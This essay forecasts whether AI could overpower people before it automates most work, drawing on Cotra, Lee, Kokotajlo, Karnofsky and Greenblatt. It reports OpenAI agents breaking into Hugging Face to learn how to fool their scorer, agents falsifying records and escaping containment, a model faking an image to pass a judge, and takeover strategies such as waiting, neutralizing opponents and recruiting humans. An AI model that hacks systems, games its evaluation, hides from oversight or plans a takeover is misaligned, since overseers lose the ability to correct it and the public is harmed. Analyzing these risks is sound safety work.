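OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in on July 20, four days after Hugging Face announced it. Willison (2026) notes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI made the connection when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some login credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

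OpenAI then isolated the model mainly responsible and paused part of its training of new models. It paused training again in September, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that a kill switch failed during the September incident, but OpenAI still contained the model. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training resumed on October 1, 11 days after the pause began. Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) reports that OpenAI expects to have to pause again as other problems emerge.

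None of this was a general loss of control, because OpenAI could stop the agents once it understood what they were doing. The pauses delayed its research, but that delay was far from the extreme cost in the safety report's definition. The agents also had fairly narrow aims. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that the agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool the program that scored their work. When agents discussed tampering with their records, they gave the same reason, and the investigators saw no case where the aim was to deceive people.

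Under a looser definition, OpenAI clearly did lose control. The AI researcher Stuart Russell said in November that significant loss-of-control events were already happening, according to Hindustan Times's *‘Significant loss of control’*. He said the agents had also taken over a large part of OpenAI's own computing infrastructure. The State of California alleges in a lawsuit that OpenAI repeatedly lost control of its agents, according to Centrum.cz's *AI se znovu vymkla kontrole a pronikla do cizích systémů*. OpenAI disputes the allegations. Russell's description is reasonable for individual systems, but it doesn't imply that people can no longer stop AI in general.

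The incident shows that a working off switch gives little protection when nobody knows there is a reason to use it. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that models attempting to undermine control typically failed in basic ways or got caught. That reassurance now looks dated because OpenAI's agents kept up unauthorized activity for weeks, and roughly 700 of them worked together on the attack. Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed that their models hacked real systems during testing.

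Some of the delay was avoidable. OpenAI already monitored the written reasoning of many of its models, but not in these evaluations. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This is encouraging, though OpenAI improved that monitoring with hindsight, and future agents might try harder to avoid it.

Cotra, who helped investigate the incident, had the impression that it was more than halfway from the simple cheating of six months earlier to a full AI takeover. More specifically, she worries that these agents did little to hide from people and could have done much more. She isn't sure there will be another warning this clear before it is too late.

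### A date that people may learn only afterwards

OpenAI had to go back through its records after the break-in to date the first unauthorized message to May 12. By then the agents could no longer interfere, which helped. Even so, Wijk and colleagues found falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, and most of their work covered only one week of activity. METR acknowledges in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* that a full investigation of such an incident could take weeks or months.

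People might be able to date a general loss of control only to within a range. They would still have had control when they last corrected an important system against its resistance, and would have lost it by the time such an attempt first failed. If the last success was in March 2030 and the first failure in November 2031, they lost control at some point in those 20 months. If near-full automation arrived in January 2031, nobody could say whether it came before or after the loss of control.

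Even the start of this range is uncertain. Bengio and colleagues report that some models can distinguish tests from real use, so a system might allow people to shut it down in a test but resist in real use. The end of the range might never come, because people who see nothing wrong may not try to stop the system. Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that the ability to detect loss of control has not kept pace with what AI can do.

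This biases any order based on what people notice at the time, since they can discover a loss of control only when it happens or later. Suppose people lose control in 2030, employment figures show mass automation in 2031, and the first attempt to shut down an important system fails in 2032. Almost everyone at the time would say that automation came first. Employment and energy statistics also lag, but usually by a known and fairly short time, whereas a loss of control could stay hidden for years. To judge which comes first, forecasters have to ask what AI systems would be able to do at each stage if people tried to stop them.

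## Near-full automation and why the last tasks take longest

Mass automation would be easier to notice than a loss of control, but forecasters' dates for it may still differ by decades simply because they are counting different things.

### What the 99% refers to

Including physical work probably makes the largest difference. AI could plausibly do nearly every task on a computer years before a robot can install a kitchen, and many jobs mix computer work with physical work. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, the business professor Ethan Mollick defines artificial general intelligence as AI that matches most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. He points out that this leaves out most jobs, where using a computer is one task among many. AI that could keep a nurse's records but not care for patients could still meet this definition.

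A task can also be automatable for years before it is automated. In Cotra and Lee's debate, Lee recalls watching delivery robots carry lunches around a university campus and writing that they seemed about to spread everywhere. Six years later, the company behind them is far bigger, but its robots are still rare in most places.

Forecasters also have to decide how to measure automation. The next table shows an invented company with 100 kinds of task, where AI can do the routine ones.

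| | Kinds of task | Hours a week | Weekly wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can do | 90 | 600 | $18,000 |
| Only people can do | 10 | 400 | $32,000 |
| AI's share | 90% | 60% | 36% |

All three percentages are correct if they are based on hours and wages from before the company automates anything. Once the company hands the routine work to AI, it pays wages only for tasks that AI can't do, so AI's share of paid work appears to be zero.

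The share of jobs AI can fully automate can be much lower than the share of tasks it can do. Suppose every job consists of 20 tasks and AI can do 95% of all tasks, with the exceptions scattered at random. AI can then do every task in only 36% of jobs (0.95^20). If AI can do 99% of tasks, that share rises to 82%.

Finally, the list of tasks changes. Kokotajlo uses the tasks of 2023, but near-full automation may come much later if new tasks are included. If AI could do 99% of today's tasks in 2036, but new tasks that only people could do made up a tenth of paid work by then, AI could do only about 89% of that year's work.

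### The arithmetic of the last few percent

Suppose a project takes 100 hours, and AI can do 95 hours of that work 100 times as fast. That part now takes 0.95 hours, but the rest still takes 5. The whole project takes 5.95 hours, so it goes about 17 times as fast.

| Share of the work done 100 times as fast | Speed of the whole | Share of the remaining time that people take | Speed if AI's part took no time |
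|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 times | 92% | 10 times |
| 95% | 17 times | 84% | 20 times |
| 99% | 50 times | 50% | 100 times |
| 99.9% | 91 times | 9% | 1,000 times |
| 100% | 100 times | 0% | no limit |

By Amdahl's law, once 95% of a project's work is automated, making the AI even faster hardly helps, but automating another 4% of the work makes the project three times as fast. Companies therefore have a strong incentive to automate the last tasks, which may partly offset their difficulty.

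The Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, apply a similar idea to the whole economy. They call tasks "weak links" when a shortage of one limits total output, however much the economy produces of the others. A car factory with unlimited engines and no brakes can't sell any cars. In their model, the elasticity of substitution between tasks is below 1. At an elasticity of 0.5, and with equally important tasks, the formula is

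total output = 1 ÷ (average of 1/output over all tasks)

If machines multiply output by 100 in 95% of tasks and nothing changes in the rest, total output rises about 17 times, as in the table. This assumes that workers whose tasks are automated don't move to the remaining tasks. If they could all do those tasks as well as the people already doing them, the remaining tasks would have 20 times as many workers and total output would rise about 83 times. In practice, many of the displaced workers would need years of training to become electricians or surgeons.

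Jones and Tonetti find that the main benefit of automation comes after a company switches from people to machines. A company switches when the two cost the same, so it gains almost nothing at first. It gains later because machines improve faster than people do, historically by at least 5 percentage points a year. They estimate that if no further tasks had been automated after 1950, American businesses would have had essentially no productivity growth from then until 2023, apart from growth that came from adding more workers and machines.

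The model predicts that growth will speed up for at least 75 years, but very slowly. Output is only 4% higher by 2040, and 19% higher by 2060, than it would be without the acceleration. If machine productivity grows 5 percentage points a year faster than human productivity, the ratio between them takes about 90 years to rise 100-fold. The next 75 years look much the same whether machines eventually do everything or people keep a few tasks forever. If people do keep a few tasks, those tasks eventually limit growth to the rate at which people get more productive at them, and nearly all income goes to the people who do them.

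These numbers are preliminary, and the estimates of how many tasks each industry had automated came from ChatGPT. More importantly, the model is based on past automation. In a fast takeoff, AI would improve far faster relative to people than machines have in the past, so the model's dates are a poor guide to that case. But weak links could delay the effects on output even after AI could do most tasks.

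### How much remote work AI can do

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on 240 freelance projects that clients had paid for, including product designs, animated advertisements and data analysis. Scale AI, which helped develop the test, says the median project takes a professional about 11.5 hours and pays $200. An agent gets the client's brief and files, and its score is the share of projects where human evaluators judge its work to be at least as good as the freelancer's.

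The best score was 2.5% in October 2025 and 15.8% in July 2026. By November 10, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%, according to Welingelichte Kringen's *AI maakt nu 41 procent van echte freelanceklussen af* (2026). The next best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 21.3%. The Center for AI Safety, the test's other developer, says that scores are doubling every three months, which fits these figures. One more doubling would bring the best score to 83%, and it couldn't double again after that because the maximum is 100%.

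Some of the improvement came from better testing conditions. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the July models had up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional applications, and a second AI agent that criticized drafts until it accepted them or the budget ran out. The budget was $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5. This is a reasonable way to find out what AI can do, but it means the trend reflects both better models and better use of them.

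AI does well at sound effects, logos, reports and looking up data. It has the most trouble with projects where many files have to be consistent with each other, such as a 3D model of a house that has to be right from every side. In these projects one bad part can spoil the rest, as in the weak-link model.

How long a project takes a person doesn't predict whether AI will fail at it. The Center for AI Safety found that AI could finish some projects in minutes that would take a person hours, but couldn't transcribe music or test a real-time game, which a skilled person can do quickly. Predicting near-full automation from the length of the tasks AI can complete is therefore risky, because the last tasks to be automated may be short.

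Checking the work may be one of the last tasks to be automated. The developers built an AI judge and adjusted it until its scores for older models matched those of human evaluators. The judge then gave GPT-5.5 17.9%, while people had given it 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom design. A judge had to open the 3D model in the right software to notice, and AI judges are bad at this for the same reason that AI workers are.

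Even a score of 100% on this test wouldn't mean that AI could do all remote work. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, argue that the projects are too self-contained to show this. The test includes no conversations with clients or assignments that last for months.

Epoch tested AI on tasks its own staff do, including graphic design and planning research. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch repeated the test in November with newer models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that none of the six models met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. A model can have a fairly high average score and still fall short of that standard, because a manager who receives a report that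 is two-thirds right has to find and fix the other third.

### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

Writing on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra proposes three stages of automation based on whether machines could keep an industry going without people, which a percentage of tasks doesn't show. Machines reach "adequacy" in a sector when they can just barely produce something without people. They reach "parity" when removing the machines would reduce output more than removing the people would, and "supremacy" when removing the people would increase output.

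The first row below follows Cotra's description of farming. She thinks yields would fall by well over 90% without modern machinery, but to zero without people. The numbers in the other rows are invented.

| Stage | Output with both | Output without people | Output without machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farming today | 100 | 0 | under 10 |
| Adequacy | 100 | 2 | 10 |
| Parity | 100 | 30 | 29 |
| Supremacy | 100 | 104 | 5 |

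Computers already play chess better than any human. A person working with a chess computer can avoid losing by accepting all its moves, but otherwise only gets in the way.

Cotra applies the stages to AI research and AI production, the two sectors she expects to set the pace for the rest. AI production includes chip factories, their equipment suppliers, power plants and everything else needed to make and run AI.

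She thinks AI research is very close to adequacy but probably not there yet. If AI agents had to replace all human researchers today, she would expect them to get badly stuck within weeks. METR estimates that research at Anthropic goes about twice as fast as before, so removing the AI would probably slow it by up to half. If removing the people would bring it nearly to a halt, AI research is still well short of parity.

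Cotra expects production to reach each stage later than research does. Unlike research, production requires building machines that can mine ore, repair transformers and keep chip factories clean, and installing them in thousands of places. She expects research to help by producing AI that can learn new skills from orders of magnitude less data. After that, she thinks production mainly requires spreading the AI widely enough and building enough machinery for it to operate. Much of her disagreement with Lee is about how easy that would be.

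She expects that by the time AI reaches supremacy in production, people will be useless in any physical contest with a measurable result, including war. AI systems could then easily take over if they wanted to, though they might gain the ability to overpower people much earlier.

### Whether AI could do without people

Self-sufficient AI is roughly what Cotra means by adequacy in production, with the added requirement that the AI population can keep growing. AI that could replace its worn-out chips but never make additional ones wouldn't count as self-sufficient. Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within 10 years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median is 50 years, and he gives a 10% or 20% chance that it never happens.

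Lee and Cotra disagree first about what holds robots back. Lee emphasizes the human hand, which has a huge number of touch sensors and can apply just enough force to pick something up without crushing it. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, mentioned the roboticist Rodney Brooks' argument that nobody has sensors good enough to record the touch data that robots would need to learn from. Cotra thinks robots mostly lack good enough brains, as she thinks self-driving cars did. Lee agrees that hands needn't be perfect, because people could redesign other machines with bigger knobs if robots were cheap and reliable.

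Lee's argument about durability is harder to answer. A human body can work for decades and heals from cuts, whereas a prototype robot might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a battery and need repairs after a few days. Cotra asks whether it would make sense to extrapolate the trend, as people do for solar panels, if good robots existed and production doubled every year. Lee accepts this for manufacturing and cost, but not for reliability. He says that Waymo's self-driving software handled 99% of cases correctly ten years ago, and that it was very hard to predict how long it would take to reach 99.99%.

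Simple arithmetic shows how much both points matter. Cotra believes that companies now make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots a year. If they started at 10,000 a year and doubled output every year, they would have made a million in total after about seven years and 100 million after about 13. But if factories made a million robots a year and each lasted only a week, fewer than 20,000 would be working at any time, compared with an eventual 10 million if each lasted ten years.

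Another argument is that some work depends on tacit knowledge, which experts have but never write down. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared and left only the machines and textbooks, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of people in Taiwan know things like which settings stop a particular machine from failing. Cotra answers that companies will train AI on this knowledge because it is profitable, and that smarter AI will be better at working things out by trial and error. Her answer is fairly convincing for chip factories, since AI could learn alongside the experts for years before it had to manage without them.

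The argument is less convincing for the thousands of obscure suppliers that chip factories rely on because, as Collier pointed out, automating each one may make little money. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to do this work, much as language models learned to write essays and answer history questions from the same broad training.

Lee also thinks people and robots will keep working together for a long time. A specialized robot bolted to the floor is usually cheaper and sturdier than a humanoid one, and can do most of a job if somebody brings it the parts. He therefore expects companies to automate 95% to 99% of a job, hire a person for the rest, and expand production that way. This would make many companies very productive without making AI self-sufficient.

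Cotra guesses that it takes tens of millions of people to sustain today's AI, and Lee agrees. She can imagine an AI civilization with millions of robots and only thousands of people, who would wear cameras and earpieces and follow the AI's instructions. Lee thinks this arrangement could be technically possible a decade or more before full self-sufficiency, but with far more people, because the tasks that robots can't do would be scattered around the world. If a mine in Chile has such a task, someone has to be at that mine. He suggests at least millions of people, perhaps tens or hundreds of millions. Cotra would like researchers to map the whole AI supply chain and track how the number changes, because an AI that needed only a few thousand people might be able to coerce or recruit them.

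AI might also become self-sufficient without a large robot workforce. Cotra suggests that superintelligent systems could direct people and robots in laboratory research to create tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee doesn't rule this out, but thinks it could take decades. He compares it to flight, where engineers can build airliners but are nowhere near building a bird that lands on a branch. They disagree about how quickly an AI much smarter than any person could discover radically new technology, and neither has much evidence. Self-sufficiency by this route would depend much more on takeoff speed, because the AI would not have to wait for factories to build millions of robots.

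### What robots can do now

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that robots still struggle in unstructured environments, except for self-driving cars, which are now used on a large scale. More recent results show rapid improvement, particularly in software.

On November 10, 2026, Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2.5, an AI model that controls robots, after testing it on more than 200 tasks. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) compares its success rate on three of those tasks with an earlier model's.

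| Task | Earlier model | Gemini Robotics 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Closing the lid of a toolbox | 0% | 93% |
| Taking down a hanging cup and putting it on a table | 29% | 75% |
| Sweeping rubbish into a dustpan with a brush | 0% | 52% |

Most people could do all three nearly every time, so the gap on the dustpan is still large.

Humanoid robots running the model also worked on active Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, according to Infobae's *Robots de Google hacen más de 200 tareas* (2026). They moved loose parts from bins into trays in the order the line needed, and succeeded 96% of the time. At one attempt every two minutes, a robot would fail about ten times in an eight-hour shift. A job with ten steps in a row, each with a 96% chance of success, would go right only about two-thirds of the time.

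UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots* reports that DeepMind's Kanishka Rao said closing the remaining 4% gap would be difficult. Carolina Parada, who leads DeepMind's robotics work, said developers have to choose between the highest accuracy in particular situations and the ability to do a wide range of tasks. Self-sufficient AI would need both, so this trade-off is a serious problem for it.

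Some evidence also supports Cotra's view that brains matter more than bodies. On RoboDojo, a test in which AI controls a simulated robot with two arms, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9%, compared with 27.6% for Fable 5.1, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. The simulated robot was the same, so better software must explain the improvement. But RoboDojo and the Mercedes-Benz trial provide very little evidence about Lee's concerns over durability and repair. Simulated arms don't wear out, and Google did not disclose how long the robots in the Mercedes-Benz trial worked or how many attempts they made, according to 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026).

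## Why AI could overpower people before it can do every job

AI might be able to win a contest for power even if its robots still drop one part in 25 and so can't run a car factory alone. Kokotajlo argued in 2020 that people could pass the point of no return before AI had noticeably sped up world economic growth. His case, with some additions by other writers, rests on the five premises below. They concern what AI could do to human opposition if it tried, whatever its goals.

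### A contest for power takes fewer kinds of skill

Near-full automation requires AI that can replace electricians, nurses, miners and thousands of other kinds of worker. Winning power takes far fewer skills, such as planning, persuasion and technical research. Kokotajlo suggests that AI might master politics or war before it can speed up a whole economy. He points out that AI has previously learned things people thought were difficult before things they thought were easy. Someone seeking power can also choose methods that suit their strengths, whereas a car company has to do every task needed to make a working car.

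But the few skills on the list may be among the hardest. When Patel interviewed Greenblatt on the Dwarkesh Podcast, he proposed a test of a truly superhuman AI: whether it could enter Texas politics in the 1940s and outmaneuver Lyndon Johnson. Greenblatt expects AI to replace Patel's video editors around the time it fully automates AI research, and to reach Johnson's level of political skill later. Political skill is hard to check and slow to practice, so AI companies can't easily train for it.

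AI might make up for mediocre skills with numbers. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic, considers this possibility in the Cold Takes post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*. He imagines AI that can do anything a remote worker can, and no more. Using a framework of Cotra's, he calculates that the computing power used to train the first such system could run several hundred million copies of it for about a year. That is more than 1,000 times Google's staff and over 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces, including reserves.

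The AI in Karnofsky's scenario can do anything a remote worker can do, so it could already do nearly every remote job. The scenario therefore supports the claim that AI could take over before it can do physical work and before companies have put it to use, but not before it can automate remote work.

### One expensive system may be enough

New AI capabilities tend to be very expensive at first. Kokotajlo gives the example of a single very smart AI that costs $1 million a day to run and effectively controls a political faction without formally leading it. Many governments and large companies could afford the $365 million a year if they thought it would bring them decisive influence.

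The same system would be too expensive for ordinary jobs. A worker who earns $30 an hour costs $240 for an eight-hour day, so the AI would have to do the work of about 4,200 such workers to be worth its price. If it did the work of only one, its price would have to fall to $240 a day.

| Cost of the AI each year, compared with the year before | Years until it costs $240 a day | Years until it costs $2,400 a day |
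|---|---|---|
| One half | 12.0 | 8.7 |
| One quarter | 6.0 | 4.4 |
| One tenth | 3.6 | 2.6 |

The last column is for a job that pays ten times as much. Automation would spread from the best-paid jobs downward, and near-full automation could come anywhere from a few years to more than a decade after the first powerful system.

These figures depend on the first AI able to gain power being expensive, and it may not be. The agents in the Remote Labor Index had budgets smaller than a typical freelancer's fee. Karnofsky's scenario implies far lower costs. If a training run cost $10 billion and the same computing power then ran 300 million copies for a year, each copy would cost about $33 a year, and the AI would be cheaper than nearly every worker as soon as it existed.

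Kokotajlo and Karnofsky can't be describing the same system. If AI is cheap, it has the advantage of numbers, but cost no longer delays automation. In a middle case, a developer spends $1 million a day running many copies of a fairly cheap model and giving them a long time to think. This could produce performance that no employer would pay for in an ordinary job, so I expect cost to create some gap, though probably a smaller one than the table implies.

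### Economic effects may take longer to appear

To raise output with AI, companies have to design products around it, test them and build factories, often in markets where established firms have already paid their fixed costs. Kokotajlo thinks this could delay the economic effects of a new capability by several years. Technologies such as the steam engine and the electric dynamo can even lower output at first, while businesses pay to reorganize around them. Political and military contests are sometimes much quicker, as when Hernán Cortés conquered Mexico in two years.

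Christiano discussed this with Kokotajlo and still expected growth to accelerate before the point of no return. He thinks AI will shorten product development enough for companies to deploy each generation in the months or years before a much better one arrives. This is most plausible for software, since a company can switch to a new model far faster than it can build a chip factory.

Wars and political struggles can also last many years. Kokotajlo accepts this but says that such variation helps his case. It does support his claim that economic growth is a poor guide to when the point of no return will come, because two widely varying delays will rarely match, but it doesn't show which delay is shorter.

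### AI can rely on human workers

An AI system that took control would not need robots to run power stations while people were still running them. Most workers never meet the people whose decisions they carry out, and they have their own reasons to keep the electricity on. Karnofsky compares AI without bodies to a huge population of skilled people on another planet who can reach Earth only through the internet. He thinks they would still be a serious threat, because they could earn money and recruit allies on Earth.

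People could resist a takeover by refusing to cooperate or switching the computers off. When Cotra and Lee discussed an AI that directs people through cameras and earpieces, Lee said he hoped people wouldn't put up with it. Karnofsky agrees that the risk of shutdown would make a takeover harder, but thinks a large population of AI systems could probably find some way to protect itself. This may be the weakest step in his case, because he offers possibilities rather than evidence.

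Refusing to cooperate with an AI works only if enough people know what is happening and act together. They might not know, and some might gain from helping the AI. Cortés, for example, relied on local allies for about 98% of his army.

Cotra says AI would seemingly have to be self-sufficient before it could kill all humans, since it would otherwise lose the people who maintain it. An AI that only took power could leave those people at work.

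### Neutralizing opposition is easier than conquest

A misaligned AI could take over without defeating an army if nobody used military force against it. Kokotajlo wrote in 2020 that such an AI's opponents were a tiny group of researchers who wrote blog posts about it. If governments and companies kept ignoring them, the AI's position would improve with time. If the people in charge already believed in a defective safety method, the AI would only have to agree with them.

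The opposition has grown since then. OpenAI itself paused training after its agents broke into Hugging Face, and people who have never thought about AI risk would presumably resist a takeover if they saw one coming.

People might not notice that they are losing control. Greenblatt told 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit with a podcast, that perhaps the most plausible story is one where "humans give the AIs everything they need". In this story, the AI systems behave well in public and do a lot of good, while quietly distorting the research that would reveal their real aims. People like the results, so they keep handing over more power.

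Still, an AI that has avoided a fight may not be able to win one. This premise is therefore a good reason to expect an early point of no return, but a much weaker reason to expect that AI could overpower people early.

### Kokotajlo's routes

Kokotajlo listed eight ways people could pass the point of no return before world output accelerates, and said he had probably missed others. The eight fall into five kinds.

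| Kind | What happens | Why output has not yet accelerated |
|---|---|---|
| A jump in capability | AI improves itself very quickly, or research tools improve so fast that a dangerous one appears before the useful ones have spread | There hasn't been time |
| A contest for power | AI wins politically or militarily | Winning is quicker, cheaper or takes easier skills |
| Weakened opposition | AI neutralizes its critics, a dismissive company or government uses AI to win the argument, or persuasive AI damages public reasoning | Persuasion is easier than rebuilding industry |
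| Catastrophe | AI or people cause a disaster from which humanity can't recover | Destruction is easier than growth |
| Withheld technology | Rival superpowers keep their best AI to themselves | The useful AI isn't for sale |

He argues that having several routes makes it more likely that at least one of them happens. If each of the five kinds had a 15% chance and they were independent, the chance of at least one would be 56%. But they are probably not independent, since several depend on shared factors such as whether developers can align their systems. If either all five happened or none did, the chance would be only 15%.

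The list is also one-sided, because it omits the ways growth could accelerate first. Only the first two kinds clearly involve AI that could overpower everyone. Weaker AI in human hands could bring about most of the others.

### The European conquests

Kokotajlo offers European colonization as a historical precedent. He thinks people outside Europe had passed a point of no return by 1700. By then, European powers directly ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and they dominated the oceans. The Industrial Revolution is usually dated from 1760, and by his reading world output began to grow really fast only around 1850.

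The conquerors often had few soldiers. *Cortes, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* describes how Afonso de Albuquerque set out to capture strategic ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal, a small country with no obvious technological lead over India, China or the Middle East. He usually had about a thousand European soldiers and was outnumbered in most battles, but he completed the plan by 1513.

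Christiano describes a slow takeoff as something like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. At that speed, the 150 years from 1700 to 1850 would shrink to 1.5 to 15 years.

One commenter questioned whether growth had been normal before 1700. Britain's population grew by about 0.14% a year between 1000 and 1500, and by 0.39% a year between 1500 and 1700. World population growth doubled between the same two periods, from 0.09% to 0.18% a year. Even 0.14% a year was fast by earlier standards. Sustained from 5000 BC to AD 1000, it would have multiplied the population about 4,000-fold, when the true figure was probably nearer 50. On this view, an observer watching the leading countries would have seen the acceleration during the conquests. Kokotajlo agreed that growth in the most advanced countries was a better measure than world growth, but maintained that the point of no return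 had come before 1700.

The analogy has other weaknesses. Disease killed huge numbers of people in the Americas, although it gave Afonso no such help in Asia. Portugal could send reinforcements, and nobody in India could switch its soldiers off. Three famous successes are also weak evidence of how often small expeditions failed. The main weakness is that the Europeans could already do every kind of work that the people they conquered could do, so the precedent includes no conqueror that lacked most ordinary skills. It does show that power can shift before the effects appear in economic growth, which is all Kokotajlo claims for it.

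### How the speed of takeoff changes the argument

Suppose companies have automated 20% of paid work when takeoff begins, and automate another 10 percentage points each year. How much they have automated by the time AI can overpower people then depends mostly on how long takeoff lasts.

| Length of takeoff | Automated if AI can overpower people halfway through | Automated if it can do so only at the end |
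|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 25% | 30% |
| 3 years | 35% | 50% |
| 8 years | 60% | 100% |

Automation would probably speed up as AI improved, but a shortage of chips could slow it down. Greenblatt roughly estimated in 2025 that OpenAI used a quarter of its computing power to serve customers. He thinks that once AI can do AI research, a company might devote nearly all its computing power to AI researchers, experiments and training, and raise prices for customers. Automation in other industries could then stall or even reverse while AI was improving fastest.

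A fast takeoff therefore widens the gap between AI being able to overpower people and actually automating their jobs, but it narrows the gap between being able to overpower people and being able to do their jobs. If AI goes from expert level to far beyond it in a year, it also becomes able to do nearly all remote work within that year, so the two capabilities may arrive only months apart. Physical work could still take longer, because somebody has to build the robots.

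The argument is weaker if takeoff is slow, because AI has time to become cheap, companies have time to adopt it, and people have time to notice smaller failures and respond. Kokotajlo describes a slow takeoff in which loss of control still comes first. Profitable applications of weaker AI have alarmed everyone, but they take years to spread widely enough to affect world output, and a more powerful AI can neutralize its opponents in less time than that. By the time those applications have spread, AI has advanced so far that growth jumps from 3% a year to 300% without stopping at 30%.

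That is possible, but an alarmed public would be harder to neutralize than the handful of researchers he had in mind elsewhere. A slow takeoff would also help AI in some ways, because more factories, weapons and government offices would depend on it by the time it could take over.

### Weak links in a conflict

One objection is that a takeover attempt could fail because AI lacks a single skill. Vermeer (2025), a scientist at the RAND Corporation, makes a similar argument about human extinction in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. He lists four capabilities that AI would need to cause it, including the ability to survive without people. If AI had a 60% chance of gaining each capability and these chances were independent, it would have only a 13% chance of gaining all four.

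Extinction is harder to achieve than takeover. The chances of success at each task are unlikely to be independent, because an AI smart enough for one task is more likely to manage the others, and a fast takeoff would strengthen that connection. But in a conflict, failure at one task can still undermine the rest. In 80,000 Hours' *#226*, a 2025 interview, Karnofsky guessed that many of the obstacles would come from AI systems at different companies having to coordinate. The roughly 700 agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face did coordinate, but they all belonged to OpenAI and were working on similar tasks.

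A lack of physical equipment could also limit AI's ability to overpower people. Greenblatt says people disagree a great deal about how much thinking helps with a takeover and how much depends on having equipment such as missiles.

### Defenders with AI of their own

People could have help against hostile AI, both from defensive technology and from other AI. In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo (2025) shared a reply to a takeover scenario he had helped write. The reply is by Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, who argues that the takeover might fail largely because of better defensive technology. Karnofsky also sees some hope, because responsible companies could use their AI to detect and counter rogue systems, and he thinks the side with 90% of the resources usually wins.

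How much this helps depends on how far ahead the attacker is. Buterin told 80,000 Hours that if every AI grows exponentially at the same rate, the ratio between them stays the same, but if growth rates rise, a small lead gets bigger. For example, an AI that starts at a capability of 1.1 would pull further ahead of one that starts at 1 if each AI's yearly growth rate equaled its current level, so that an AI at level 2 was growing at 200% a year.

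| Time | Follower | Leader | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1.1 | 1.1 times |
| 6 months | 2 | 2.4 | 1.2 times |
| 9.6 months | 5 | 9.2 | 1.8 times |
| 10.8 months | 10 | 110 | 11 times |

Growth this extreme would run into limits, but the example shows why a defender who is slightly behind might be helpless in a fast takeoff, even if the same gap might be safe in a slow one.

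Critics of Buterin's reply argued that the defensive technology would itself come from AI. If the best systems were all misaligned and working together, they could choose not to build the technology that would stop them, or build a poor version of it. Karnofsky likewise argues that a balance of power between companies or countries does little good if their AI systems side with each other against people. The outcome would then depend on the total strength of AI compared with that of people.

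The objection is much stronger if some of the best AI is well aligned. Even then, people might have to decide which of two AI systems to believe when each accuses the other, and the evidence could be too technical for them to judge.

### Reasons to wait

AI that depends on people for electricity and chips has a reason to avoid a conflict that would disrupt those supplies, because it could win and still lose the electricity it needs to run. This dependence partly limits what the AI can do, but it matters less if the AI can take control while leaving existing institutions in place.

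Dependence may have more effect on when an AI acts. Karnofsky thinks an AI's best strategy could be to just be helpful, because people would then put it in charge of more and more and improve its capabilities themselves. Greenblatt says an AI might instead act early because other AI systems might replace or outcompete it, people might get better at controlling it, or it might be impatient.

In an invented example, an AI has a 40% chance of taking over if it tries now and a 90% chance if it waits three years without being corrected or replaced. If the chance of people correcting or replacing it is 15% each year, waiting gives it a 55% chance overall (0.9 × 0.85³), so waiting is better for it. If that yearly chance is 30%, waiting gives it only 31%, so acting now is better. Greenblatt hopes that improving safety measures will make acting early the better option for AI systems, because an early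 attempt is easier to catch and would give people evidence of the danger.

If an AI waited until robots could do everything, it would openly take over after near-full automation, even though it could have done so long before.

### How much earlier than full automation

In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), takeover has to come before full automation almost by definition. An economy needs political, military and managerial decisions, so full automation requires AI to make them. This holds only if full automation means automating every task. Leaders and generals do far less than 1% of paid work, so AI could do 99% of it while people kept these jobs. People might also let AI make such decisions but keep the power to overrule it.

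Cotra thinks takeover would be trivial by the time AI reaches supremacy in AI production, so that stage is the latest point at which takeover would become possible. Writing on Planned Obsolescence, she places it well after AI could only just sustain itself, but she doesn't say how much earlier a difficult takeover would become possible.

She also expects AI research to reach adequacy within a couple of years, parity a couple of years after that, and supremacy within another year, or about five years in all. She thinks self-sufficient AI, which has to come before supremacy in production, is more likely than not within ten years. Greenblatt thinks takeover becomes "pretty plausible" fairly soon after AI automates AI research. If he is right and her dates are roughly correct, AI could overpower people several years before it could run the mines, power plants and chip factories better without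 them.

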